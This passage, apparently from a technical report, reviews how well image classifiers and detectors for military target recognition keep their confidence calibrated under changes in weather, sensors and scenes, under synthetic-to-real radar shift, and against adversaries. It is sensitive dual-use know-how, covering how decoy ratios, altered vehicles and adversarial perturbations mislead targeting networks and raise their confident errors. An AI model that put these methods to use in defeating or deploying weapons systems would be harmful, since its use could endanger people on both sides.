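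An invented example with two classes suggests why adding textures to the calibration set works and what its drawback is. Suppose the set holds 1,000 real images, and the network gives each a confidence of 0.95 and gets 950 right. The best temperature is 1. Now add 100 textures to which the network also gives 0.95. Each counts as half right, so accuracy on the set falls to 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%. The best temperature rises to 1.28, which lowers every confidence to 0.91. If accuracy in the new conditions has dropped to 91%, the network is now calibrated there, but its confidence in the old conditions is four points too low.

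On this reading, the textures lower confidence across the board and contain no information about the new scanner. Consistent with this, plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method that sets a temperature for each image, and calibration on familiar data often got worse. The textures also tended to harm ensembles, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence. A weapon operating at a fixed coverage would gain little from lowering confidence this way, since temperature scaling hardly changes which answers rank highest.

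Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features in the network lie from those of the training images, which should give better results. It helped considerably with mammograms, but it made some calibration methods worse on tissue slides and changed little on chest X-rays and the two subtype tasks.

Training can also discourage high confidence. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number, and entropy regularization lowers the loss when the network spreads probability across classes. Among networks with no later calibration, those trained with both had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on new data in seven of the eight tasks. After calibration with a method such as temperature scaling, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference.

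### New camera sites and later satellite images

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested many of the same methods on recorded shifts and artificial corruption. The table gives the ECE for photographs from new camera-trap sites, satellite images of buildings and land taken in different years from the training images, and small photographs at the strongest level of corruption.

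| Method | New camera sites | Satellite, all regions | Satellite, worst region | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.140 | 0.353 | 0.526 | 0.217 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.138 | 0.349 | 0.520 | 0.141 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 0.128 | 0.271 | 0.075 |

Ensembles rank first in every column, as they did in the corruption experiments of Ovadia and colleagues. Dropout cut the error by about a third on corrupted photographs but hardly reduced it on the recorded shifts. A designer who relied on corruption tests would therefore have overestimated dropout's benefit at the new camera sites. The difference may come from training, though, because Seligmann and colleagues trained the networks for the last column from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ones for the other three.

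The single network already had an ECE of 0.104 at familiar camera sites, so about three quarters of its error at new sites was present without the shift. Seligmann and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, which might have removed much of that part.

The satellite results are worse for anyone who wants to use a threshold. Nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, so adding the ECE to the accuracy roughly gives the average confidence. Over all regions, the single network was right 52% of the time with an average confidence of 0.87. In the worst region it was right only 31% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.84. The ensemble's confidence fell more, from 0.70 over all regions to 0.61 in the worst, but this was still much less than the fall in its accuracy, from 57% to 34%.

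Lehmann and colleagues' five heads on one frozen encoder achieved little. For their image tasks, Seligmann and colleagues also started all ensemble members from one pretrained network, with only the last layer differing, but then fine-tuned the whole network for each member. This seems to have made the members usefully different. In two tasks on written comments and product reviews, however, fine-tuned ensembles of a small language model brought almost no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all the members there settled on much the same solution.

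### Streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Driving data come closer to a change of weather on a battlefield. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested networks that assign a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 European cities in daylight and mostly good weather. They were then tested on IDD, recorded in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and ACDC, recorded in fog, rain, snow and at night. Overlap in the table is the agreement between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, with a maximum of 1.

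| Network | Overlap: Europe / India / bad conditions | ECE: Europe / India / bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older design) | 0.76 / 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.007 / 0.052 / 0.195 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.82 / 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.008 / 0.053 / 0.201 |
| Segmenter | 0.76 / 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.008 / 0.041 / 0.186 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 0.81 / 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.019 / 0.065 / 0.214 |

The newer networks were much more accurate than the old one in bad conditions, but their confidence was no better calibrated. The ACDC figures combine fog, rain, snow and night, so they don't show which condition did the most harm.

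A temperature fitted on European streets nearly eliminated the calibration error there but helped only marginally in India or in bad conditions. De Jorge and colleagues then sorted the calibration images into 16 groups of similar scenes, fitted a temperature to each group, and gave every new image the temperature of the nearest group. This helped little unless the groups included images from the new conditions. If all the groups are sunny, for example, a foggy image gets a temperature fitted to sunny scenes.

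Local temperature scaling worked better. It trains a small additional network to predict each pixel's temperature from the image and the logits. This network was trained only on European streets in good weather, but it gave higher temperatures to unfamiliar images. For some models, it beat a single temperature fitted on labelled images from the bad conditions. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it also improved the ranking of right and wrong answers in bad conditions. De Jorge and colleagues call the method promising, and that caution seems fair, because its calibration error was still much higher outside Europe than in Europe.

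They also tested whether a network's confidence alone could distinguish whole Cityscapes images from images in the other two sets. The more accurate networks tended to do worse, and a small ResNet-18 did best. The most accurate network may therefore give less warning of unfamiliar surroundings.

De Jorge and colleagues did not test ensembles, but *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested them on Cityscapes images with artificial changes such as added brightness. Ensembles improved segmentation but did not reliably fix calibration, and the results depended on how the members' outputs were combined and which measure was used. Ensembles' good record in classifying whole images may therefore not extend to labelling pixels.

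### What calibration means for a detector

A classifier receives a picture of one object and names it. A weapon's sensor sees a whole scene, and a detector has to find the objects first. It draws a box around each suspected object and attaches a class and a score. Whether a box is right depends on its overlap with the true one, usually measured as intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area shared by the two boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

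A common rule counts a detection as correct if the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 90% of its boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct by this rule. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, replaces accuracy. The resulting measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE).

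A detector's calibration depends on which overlap rule is used. The same outputs may be calibrated at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and overconfident at 0.75. *Beyond Classification* (2023) therefore defines calibration with an adjustable link between score and overlap. With one setting, the score should equal the probability that the IoU passes a threshold, and with another it should equal the IoU itself. The detectors it tested were miscalibrated without recalibration. RetinaNet and FCOS detected medium-sized objects equally well, but FCOS was better calibrated on them.

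It is harder to decide what counts as a correct detection when targets are small, because an error of a few pixels lowers their IoU much more. If a box of 100 by 50 pixels is four pixels too far to the left, its IoU with the true box is 0.92. The same error with a box of 10 by 5 pixels gives 0.43, which is below the standard threshold of 0.5, so the detection counts as wrong even though it points at the right object. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared images from drones, argues that the usual overlap rule doesn't work for such small targets and trains the detector with a measure that doesn't depend on size. For a guided weapon, what should count as correct depends on how precisely it has to hit, and the 0.5 threshold was not chosen with that in mind.

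D-ECE also leaves out every object that the detector misses. Suppose there are 100 tanks in a field. On a clear day the detector reports 90 boxes at a score of 0.9, and 81 are correct. In fog it reports ten boxes at 0.9, and nine are correct. D-ECE is zero in both cases, but the number of missed tanks has risen from 19 to 91. Missing a tank may only mean a lost opportunity. Missing an ambulance beside the tank is more serious, because no threshold on the tank's score can protect a vehicle that the system hasn't detected.

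*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) raises the same objection and recommends measures that also count missed objects and background. *Correctness Metric Matters* cites Kuzucu and colleagues, who raise it too. They add that studies often compare calibration on mismatched sets of detections and that the results depend on the score threshold for discarding boxes.

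*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* reports that calibration is generally worse at the edges of an image than in the middle. D-ECE can account for this by binning boxes by score, horizontal and vertical position, width and height, as *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) does. But five bins for each of these five quantities makes 3,125 bins, too many to fill in a military test with a few hundred labelled vehicles.

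### Detectors in new surroundings

There is less evidence on object detectors under shift than on classifiers. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in new surroundings, warns that detectors can be overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can differ by class, object size and part of the image. Temperature scaling with a single temperature couldn't correct errors that vary in this way. The survey adds that calibration can get worse even when engineers have made the network's internal features similar for old and new scenes.

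Some methods build calibration into the detector's training. *Cal-DETR* (2023) reports lower D-ECE on Cityscapes, on copies of it with simulated fog, and on BDD100K, a driving dataset. The improvement tended to be smaller on data unlike the training data. On everyday photographs, one detector's D-ECE fell by 4.4 percentage points on the original images and 1.9 on corrupted ones, though a second detector's fell by 1.6 points on the originals and 2.0 on the corrupted images.

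Kuzucu and colleagues later disputed the value of this approach. According to *Correctness Metric Matters*, they found that isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR by more than seven points of D-ECE on everyday photographs under a stricter test. Isotonic regression is a simple correction applied after training. It maps each score to the precision seen on held-out data and never maps a higher score to a lower precision. Like temperature scaling, it relies on held-out data from the conditions of use, so this result on everyday photographs doesn't show which method is better in fog.

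More varied training images can worsen calibration when used on their own. In *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024), they made a detector better at finding objects in new street scenes but worse calibrated in both old and new ones. Calibration in the new scenes improved only after the researchers also trained the detector to give matching outputs for different versions of the same image.

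### Why foundation models look better here than in satellite imagery

Roschewitz and colleagues got good results with foundation models, while Lehmann and colleagues found that their pretrained encoders became badly overconfident under clouds. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained models with networks trained from scratch, whereas Lehmann and colleagues mostly compared pretrained encoders with one another. Lehmann and colleagues' encoders might still have beaten a network trained only on the satellite images.

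The two studies also used different pretrained models. Most of Roschewitz and colleagues' models had learned from general images, as had the encoders that degraded less under cloud than the Earth-observation ones in Lehmann and colleagues' tests. Roschewitz and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, while Lehmann and colleagues kept theirs frozen. Testing the same encoders under the same clouds, both frozen and fine-tuned, would show how much fine-tuning matters.

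The severity of the shift probably plays a part. An image from an unfamiliar mammography scanner is still a readable mammogram, but the satellite encoders got most images wrong even under moderate cloud. Some of the new data may also have resembled the foundation models' training data. Training images from the internet presumably include clip art and sketches, which served as the unfamiliar images in one of the eight tasks, but far fewer thermal images of armoured vehicles.

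A larger pretraining set doesn't guarantee better calibration. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced a pretraining set of 1,000 classes with one of about 21,000, ConvNeXt-B's overlap in bad conditions rose from 0.59 to 0.61, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.190 to 0.201. The ECE of a ResNet-50 hardly changed.

### From hospitals and streets to military sensors

The mammography task is the closest civilian equivalent of fitting a new sensor to an old weapon, because the equipment changes while the subject stays the same. But a radiographer positions the patient, whereas a vehicle may appear at any angle and range, partly hidden behind a wall. A scanner effect can also come from one detail of the network. Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the drop in accuracy on tissue slides from new hospitals came from batch normalization, a layer that rescales the network's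 internal values, so they left that task out of their main comparison. The same drop in a military test would be weak evidence about networks without such layers.

Street-scene datasets include the relevant weather, but often not the relevant type of sensor. Cityscapes and ACDC contain ordinary camera images, for which night is a severe change. A thermal camera may work better at night than during thermal crossover. The ranking of conditions by harm could therefore be quite different for a thermal camera, and so could the temperature-scaling parameter needed to correct for them. None of the calibration studies in this section tested off-road ground, a changed gain setting on an infrared camera, or radar.

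The direction of the errors seems most likely to carry over to other settings. In most of these tests, confidence fell too little when accuracy fell, and a temperature fitted on data from the original setting did not fix this. The size of the errors is hard to predict from these tests, since the same method left an ECE of 0.019 at new camera sites and 0.271 in the worst satellite region. An army that wanted its own figures could record the same vehicles on the same ground with the old sensor and the new one. This would be a cleaner experiment than any of these because it would separate the effect of the sensor from that of the place.

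## Classifiers trained on synthetic sensor images and tested on real ones

An army can easily collect images of its own vehicles with a new sensor, but rarely of an enemy's. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that real images of the target of interest often don't exist. Even when vehicles are available, collecting and labelling radar data is "prohibitively expensive", according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, a summary from the US defence information centre DSIAC. Designers therefore train networks on images computed from 3D models of vehicles. These networks face a shift from synthetic to real images as soon as they are put into use, even if the weather and the enemy stay the same.

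### How a program simulates a radar image

Most of this research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and in nearly all weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points on a grainy background. The bright points are places where corners and flat plates reflect energy back to the radar. The grain, called speckle, arises because each pixel combines many small surfaces' echoes that reinforce or cancel one another.

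The usual simulation method is shooting and bouncing rays. The program sends a dense grid of rays at the 3D model from the radar's direction, follows each ray from surface to surface, and adds up the returning signals, accounting for their strength and phase. It repeats this for many radar positions and frequencies, then forms an image from the results as a real radar would.

The accuracy of a simulated radar image depends on how accurately the scene is described. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *X-Fake*, list three faults of simulated vehicle images: unclear reflection points, a wrong orientation and an unrealistic background. Accuracy also depends on the vehicle's materials, since rubber and canvas reflect radar differently from steel, and on its configuration. A real tank may have an open hatch, extra fuel drums or a turned turret, each of which adds bright points missing from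 the simulated vehicle or moves existing ones.

### MSTAR, SAMPLE and extended operating conditions

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) as the standard benchmark for this work. It contains real images from an airborne radar. Researchers mostly use ten of its classes, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer, seen from almost every compass direction.

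In the standard test, the network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks score almost perfectly. Extended operating conditions are harder versions of the test, such as training at 17 degrees and testing at 30, which changes the reflections considerably. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) reports results for both tests with two classes and 25 training images per class. Accuracy was 97.4% at 15 degrees and 90.7% at 30, though the comparison isn't exact because the extended test uses fewer vehicle types. Both tests measure accuracy rather than confidence, although a new viewing angle did produce the Air Force classifier's confident errors.

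The SAMPLE dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, pairs each real image with a simulated one of the same vehicle at the same angle. Researchers can train a classifier on the simulated images and test it on the real ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, in ten classes.

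That test is easier than wartime use would be. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the simulations use 3D models of the same vehicles that appear in the real images and include no variants of any class. SAMPLE's creators also shifted the real images to align with the matching simulated ones, which is impossible for a vehicle that has no matching image.

The accuracy figures fit this criticism. Networks trained only on simulated images have reached almost 95% on SAMPLE's real images. On MSTAR, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* reports almost 71% after training on images from the MOCEM simulator, and *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) reports 75% with a later training method. These results also come from different simulators and methods, but a vehicle that engineers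 know only from parade photographs is probably closer to the MSTAR case than to SAMPLE.

### Why held-out simulated images don't help

If the held-out images come from the same simulator as the training images, they have the same faults, and the network ends up calibrated to simulated images.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a network reduces each image to one number $s$. In simulation, $s$ averages $+\mu$ for tanks and $-\mu$ for trucks, with variance $\sigma^2$ for both. In real images, clutter and speckle multiply the variance by $c$, and misplaced reflections shift every value by $b$. With equal numbers of tanks and trucks, the true odds in real images are

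$$\log\frac{P(\text{tank}\mid s)}{P(\text{truck}\mid s)} = \frac{2\mu\,(s-b)}{c\,\sigma^2}$$

In the simulator, $c=1$ and $b=0$, and the network learns that version.

If real images differ from simulated ones only in being noisier, the correct temperature is $c$, as Bahi worked out. Fitting the temperature on held-out simulated images gives 1, however many the engineer generates, and a threshold chosen on those images is too low for real ones.

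A shift in $s$ is harder to repair because it can make the classifier overconfident in one class and underconfident in another, which no single temperature can correct. With $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $b$ all equal to 1 and no extra noise, "tank" predictions made with 0.95 confidence are correct 72% of the time, while "truck" predictions made with the same confidence are correct 99% of the time.

### Confidence measured in simulation and in reality

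Few public calibration figures exist for networks trained on simulated images and tested on real ones, especially for radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys about 260 contributions and lists accuracy, generalization, robustness and efficiency as the criteria for judging such systems, but not calibration. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares calibration methods on MSTAR, where isotonic regression helped little or made results worse, but MSTAR contains no simulated images.

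The most detailed figures come from rescue robots with ordinary cameras. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two networks on 52 images from a simulated disaster arena and 72 real images from its physical copy ("SAR" here means search and rescue). One network classifies small patches of terrain as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, a version of the widely used YOLO detector, outlines objects and surfaces. For each network, the researchers fitted a temperature on separate simulated images and applied it unchanged to the real ones.

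| | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier: accuracy | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| ECE before scaling | 0.385 | 0.403 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| YOLO: accuracy on labelled pixels | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| ECE before scaling | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| Share of pixels labelled | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The terrain classifier was overconfident at every level, so its average confidence on real patches was about 0.98, and at most 16% of the patches can have had a confidence below 0.9. The classifier was therefore wrong with a confidence of 0.9 or more on at least a quarter of all real patches. Accepting only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have left a selective risk of at least 31%.

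The classifier was almost as overconfident on synthetic images as on real ones, so very little of its overconfidence came from the move to real images. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.385 to 0.403, a difference that could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for similarity between patches from the same image. A temperature of 12, fitted on synthetic images, worked on real ones because the calibration error was nearly the same.

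YOLO's error was different, because temperature scaling left it underconfident on real images. The detector was badly overconfident in simulation, so the fitted temperature was about 19. On real images it labelled very few pixels, and those labels were nearly always correct. Scaling lowered its average confidence on those pixels to about 0.34, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected almost all of the correct labels. The ECE before scaling was only 0.035, but that figure covers just the 1% of the scene that YOLO labelled.

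Both cases come from one arena, and neither network is a target classifier. But they show that a low ECE on simulated images after scaling isn't enough to tell whether the correction will also work on real images.

Argüello Ron and colleagues also tried conformal prediction on the terrain classifier. The classifier's confidences were so close to 1 that the standard method returned all five possible classes for every patch. A variant that adjusts after each prediction included the true class 95.7% of the time, but its sets averaged 4.2 classes. It also needs the true class after each prediction, and that information is seldom available to a weapon.

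### A few real images, and more varied simulated ones

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) measured how much a small number of real training images helps. They trained networks on simulated radar images of 13 vehicle types, ten of them targets, and added between 0 and 250 real images. One network correctly identified 43% of the targets with no real training images and 86% with 250, or about 19 per vehicle type. The real training images came from the same collection as the test images, so real images collected elsewhere might help less.

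They report no confidence figures, but the accuracy they report limits how often a calibrated network could be highly confident. A calibrated network that is right 43% of the time can give a confidence of 0.9 or more to at most 48% of the images, since 0.43/0.9 is about 0.48. A network that does so for a larger share is overconfident, but accuracy alone can't show whether this happens.

Engineers can also use real images for calibration instead of training. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, use a small amount of real data for both, and then build prediction sets with a chosen error rate. A few dozen real images may be enough to fit a temperature, but checking the result takes more. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate above a threshold is at most 5%, an engineer needs 59 real images above that threshold,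 all classified correctly.

When engineers have no real images of the target, they can make the simulated ones more varied so that the network doesn't rely on details peculiar to the simulator. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) takes this approach with SAMPLE, whose simulated ground is a uniform rough surface with visibly different speckle and brightness from real ground. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* instead inserts simulated vehicles into real background images, which removes the background error but leaves any error in the vehicles. Under the simple model, variation should bring the simulated noise closer to the real noise and so reduce overconfidence, but these studies judge success by recognition or detection performance.

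Huang and colleagues do the reverse, training a Bayesian network on real images and using its uncertainty to find simulated images that look wrong. This could remove the worst simulations from a training set if real images of the same classes exist.

### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled real images to bring synthetic and real data closer together. Some methods train a second network to make simulated radar images look real. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* cites work in which this gave almost 95% accuracy, but the second network couldn't improve accuracy on classes missing from its training data, which would include an enemy vehicle with no real images.

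Other methods train the classifier itself to treat old and new images alike. *PseudoCal* (2023) reports calibration for this approach on images of everyday objects, where the new images were in another style, such as clip art or product pictures. Across three adaptation methods, the average ECE after adaptation was 14.6–17.4%. Temperature scaling on the old labelled images lowered it to 6.3–7.9%, while ensembles lowered it only to 11.3–15.2%. Adaptation may therefore improve recognition but leave the confidence far too high.

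*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) fits the temperature by importance weighting. In PseudoCal's comparison, its ECE was 4.6% with one adaptation method and 11.3% with another. An older weighting method gave worse calibration than no correction in two of the three cases. Simulated images may also overlap too little with real ones for weighting to work. In the rescue arena, a simple program scored 0.999 out of a perfect 1 at distinguishing simulated images from real ones, using only average colours and their spread.

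### Ensembles that share a simulator

*Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) describes dropout and deep ensembles as promising for radar. Flynn and colleagues' results suggest that ensembles need some real data first. Averaging 25 networks raised accuracy on the targets from 86% to 92% with 250 real images, but lowered it from 43% to 35% with none.

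Flynn and colleagues attribute the decline to the individual networks' poor accuracy, which averaging only reinforced. The network trained without real images strongly favoured a few classes. If the simulator causes that bias, all 25 networks learn it, and averaging removes only the random errors that sometimes made one of them right.

### Vehicles outside the training set

Simulation can't cover every vehicle on a battlefield, so a network also has to reject types it doesn't know. Flynn and colleagues trained theirs to produce large internal values for targets and small ones for other vehicles, then set a threshold on those values. They measured separation by the chance that a target scores higher than an unknown vehicle. For the ensemble, this was 0.80 without real images and 0.95 with 250. They write that averaging always improved separation, but their table gives a single network 0.82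 without real images. Even the better ensemble was right only 74% of the time when the test included unknown vehicles, largely because many of them passed the threshold and were classified as targets.

Softmax confidence can look reliable or useless depending on which vehicles are unknown. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five MSTAR vehicles and tested it on all ten. A confidence threshold separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well. When they trained on the other five instead, the best threshold hardly changed, but the confidence scores of known and unknown vehicles overlapped heavily. All the images were real. Lee and Kim chose each threshold knowing which test vehicles were unknown, so someone setting a threshold in the field without that information would get worse results.

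Inkawhich tested a classifier trained on seven MSTAR vehicles, with 25 images of each. He compared ordinary training with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated radar images, mostly of ships, and trains the network to assign equal confidence to every class on them. The table gives the same confidence-based measure of separation, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
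|---|---|---|
| The three other MSTAR vehicles | 82% | 84% |
| Simulated vehicles, three backgrounds | 53–68% | 87–97% |
| Random noise | 21% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22% | 96% |

With ordinary training, the network was usually more confident about noise and handwritten digits than about the vehicles it had learned. Outlier exposure fixed that but barely helped with real unknown vehicles, which are the most important case for a weapon. The network was also better at rejecting simulated unknown vehicles than real ones, perhaps because it detected signs of simulation. A developer who tests rejection only on simulated vehicles may therefore overestimate how well rejection will work on real ones.

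## Confidence when an adversary changes its behavior

Unlike the weather, an opponent reacts to a weapon. He can put out more decoys, an increase that uncertainty estimates miss completely. He can change how his vehicles look, which the estimates catch only sometimes. He can also search for appearances that the network gets wrong with high confidence, and this search can target the estimates themselves.

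### More decoys, same launchers

Suppose a network tells real missile launchers from decoys and is calibrated on equal numbers of both. Among images it labels "launcher" with a confidence of 0.9, launchers outnumber decoys nine to one. The opponent then fields nine decoys for every launcher, which is another case of label shift. The new proportions cancel the nine-to-one odds, so the right confidence for the same images is 0.5.

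If class $k$ had a share $s_k$ in the test data and has a share $q_k$ in the field, the corrected probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x)\, q_k / s_k}{\sum_j p(j \mid x)\, q_j / s_j}$$

For the image above, both classes get 0.18 before the division (0.9 × 0.1/0.5 for "launcher" and 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 for "decoy"), so each has a corrected confidence of 0.5. A "launcher" answer now needs an original confidence of 0.988 to reach a corrected confidence of 0.9, while a "decoy" answer with an original confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.988.

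Dropout, ensembles and evidential networks don't react to this change, because every image still resembles the training images. Only the share of images that the network labels "launcher" changes, and that is enough to estimate the new mix. Say the network gives this label to 90% of launchers and 10% of decoys. If launchers make up a share $q$ of the objects in the field, the share labelled "launcher" is

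$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

If 18% of the unlabelled field images get the label, $q$ is 0.1. With more classes, there is one equation per class. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) describes how to solve these equations together by inverting the confusion matrix, the table of how often the network gives each label to each class. Lipton and colleagues show that this works even if the network is inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix has an inverse. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports better results from a method that calibrates the network's probabilities on the old data and then uses them in full.

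Estimating the launcher share takes many images. With 100 images, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 1% to 19%, so the corrected confidence could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.68. With 10,000 images, the corrected confidence lies between 0.47 and 0.53, but the opponent may change the mix again before anyone has collected that many.

Good decoys also defeat the method. If the network labels decoys "launcher" as often as it does launchers, the share of "launcher" labels is the same for every mix, so it can't be used to estimate the mix. Changing the decoys is worse, because the method then gives a wrong answer without warning. Suppose the opponent improves his decoys so that the network labels 30% of them "launcher", and one object in ten is still real. The network now labels 36% of images "launcher", and the formula gives a launcher share of 32.5%. If all the original answers had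 a confidence of 0.9, the "corrected" confidence is 0.81, but only 25% of the objects labelled "launcher" are launchers.

### New equipment and altered vehicles

A network can be highly confident about a type of vehicle it has never seen because it learns what separates the classes on its list, which may be much less than what defines them. With two classes, the last layer reduces an image's features $h$ to one weighted sum:

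$$\text{confidence in "tank"} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on confidence, however unusual its value. If every tank in the training images has tracks and every truck has wheels, the network can classify them accurately using tracks alone. It would then classify a tracked ambulance as a tank, with the same confidence it has for real tanks. Its confidence may be even higher if the ambulance's tracks are more distinct than those of the training tanks.

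Added armour and nets often hide the features the network relies on, which tends to lower its confidence. The weapon then holds fire, which benefits the opponent if the vehicle was a target. The dangerous errors arise when an alteration resembles something the network associates with another class. If only tanks carried anti-drone cages in the training images, the network may be more likely to mistake an ambulance for a tank after its crew welds one on. An ensemble can signal this error only if some of its members learned to use other features.

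Few public tests of this use military equipment. In the radar experiments of the previous section, even Inkawhich's specially trained network separated real unknown vehicles from known ones only 84% of the time. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, including Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network. It withheld some classes of electric motor measurements from training and checked whether the networks' uncertainty could identify those classes. Out of 100, Posterior Network scored 75, the evidential network 67, and the other two about 32. A deliberate attack later lowered those two scores only slightly, to 27.

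### Why past averages give no bound

Unlike the weather, an adversary can search for conditions in which the network is confidently wrong. Suppose 10,000 test images, 100 from each of 100 combinations of vehicle, camouflage and ground, pass a confidence threshold of 0.9, and the network misclassifies 100 of them. The errors may be spread evenly or all come from one combination that the network always gets wrong. Average calibration is the same in both cases, and so is the 1% error rate if field conditions vary as they did in the test. But an adversary who discovers the bad combination can use it everywhere, making every accepted answer wrong.

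If the average error rate is $r$, the error rate in a combination that makes up a share $w$ of the tests can be as high as $r/w$. When $w$ is no larger than $r$, the error rate can reach 100%, so the average doesn't limit the error rate in combinations that rare.

An adversary can find images that a classifier gets wrong without altering any. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that researchers selected because classifiers fail on them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) shows samples on which an ordinary 50-layer network was wrong with high confidence, while a network designed to express uncertainty was less confident in its errors. A military adversary could make a similar selection by watching which of its vehicles and decoys draw fire.

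### Attacks on confidence itself

An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to a person, that an algorithm computes to mislead a network. Most attacks aim to change the predicted class, but an attack can instead change only the confidence.

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs to make networks less confident in their right answers and more confident in their wrong ones. In one example, the network became more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that a real tank was a tank. The table gives the selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, when the attackers had no access to the network's internals and developed the attack on substitute networks. No pixel value changed by more than 0.5% of its range.

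| Source of confidence | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 runs | 9.5% | 21.3% |

The ensemble resisted the attack better than its single-model counterpart, and dropout helped a little. Accuracy was essentially unchanged throughout, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. When the attack had full access to another network, EfficientNet, it raised the average selective risk to 55%, close to the roughly 56% that the worst possible ranking would give at that network's accuracy. Almost all of the most confident fifth of EfficientNet's answers were wrong.

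Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge a weakness in their attack: the attacker has to know the true class of each image. A military opponent does know which of its launchers are real, but it normally can't edit the pixels inside a weapon's sensor. It can only change the object, and the change has to work at many ranges and angles. The experiments therefore show that these confidence measures have no built-in protection against such attacks, but not how often an attack would succeed in the field.

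Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested separate attacks that raise confidence, lower it, or combine the two. On photographs in 100 classes, a 50-layer network was right 88% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.052. The combined attack raised the ECE to 0.606 without changing any predicted class. In theory it could go higher. If all wrong answers had a confidence of 1 and all right ones the minimum of $1/K$, a network with accuracy $a$ would have

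$$\text{ECE} = (1-a) + a\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{a}{K}$$

which is 0.99 here.

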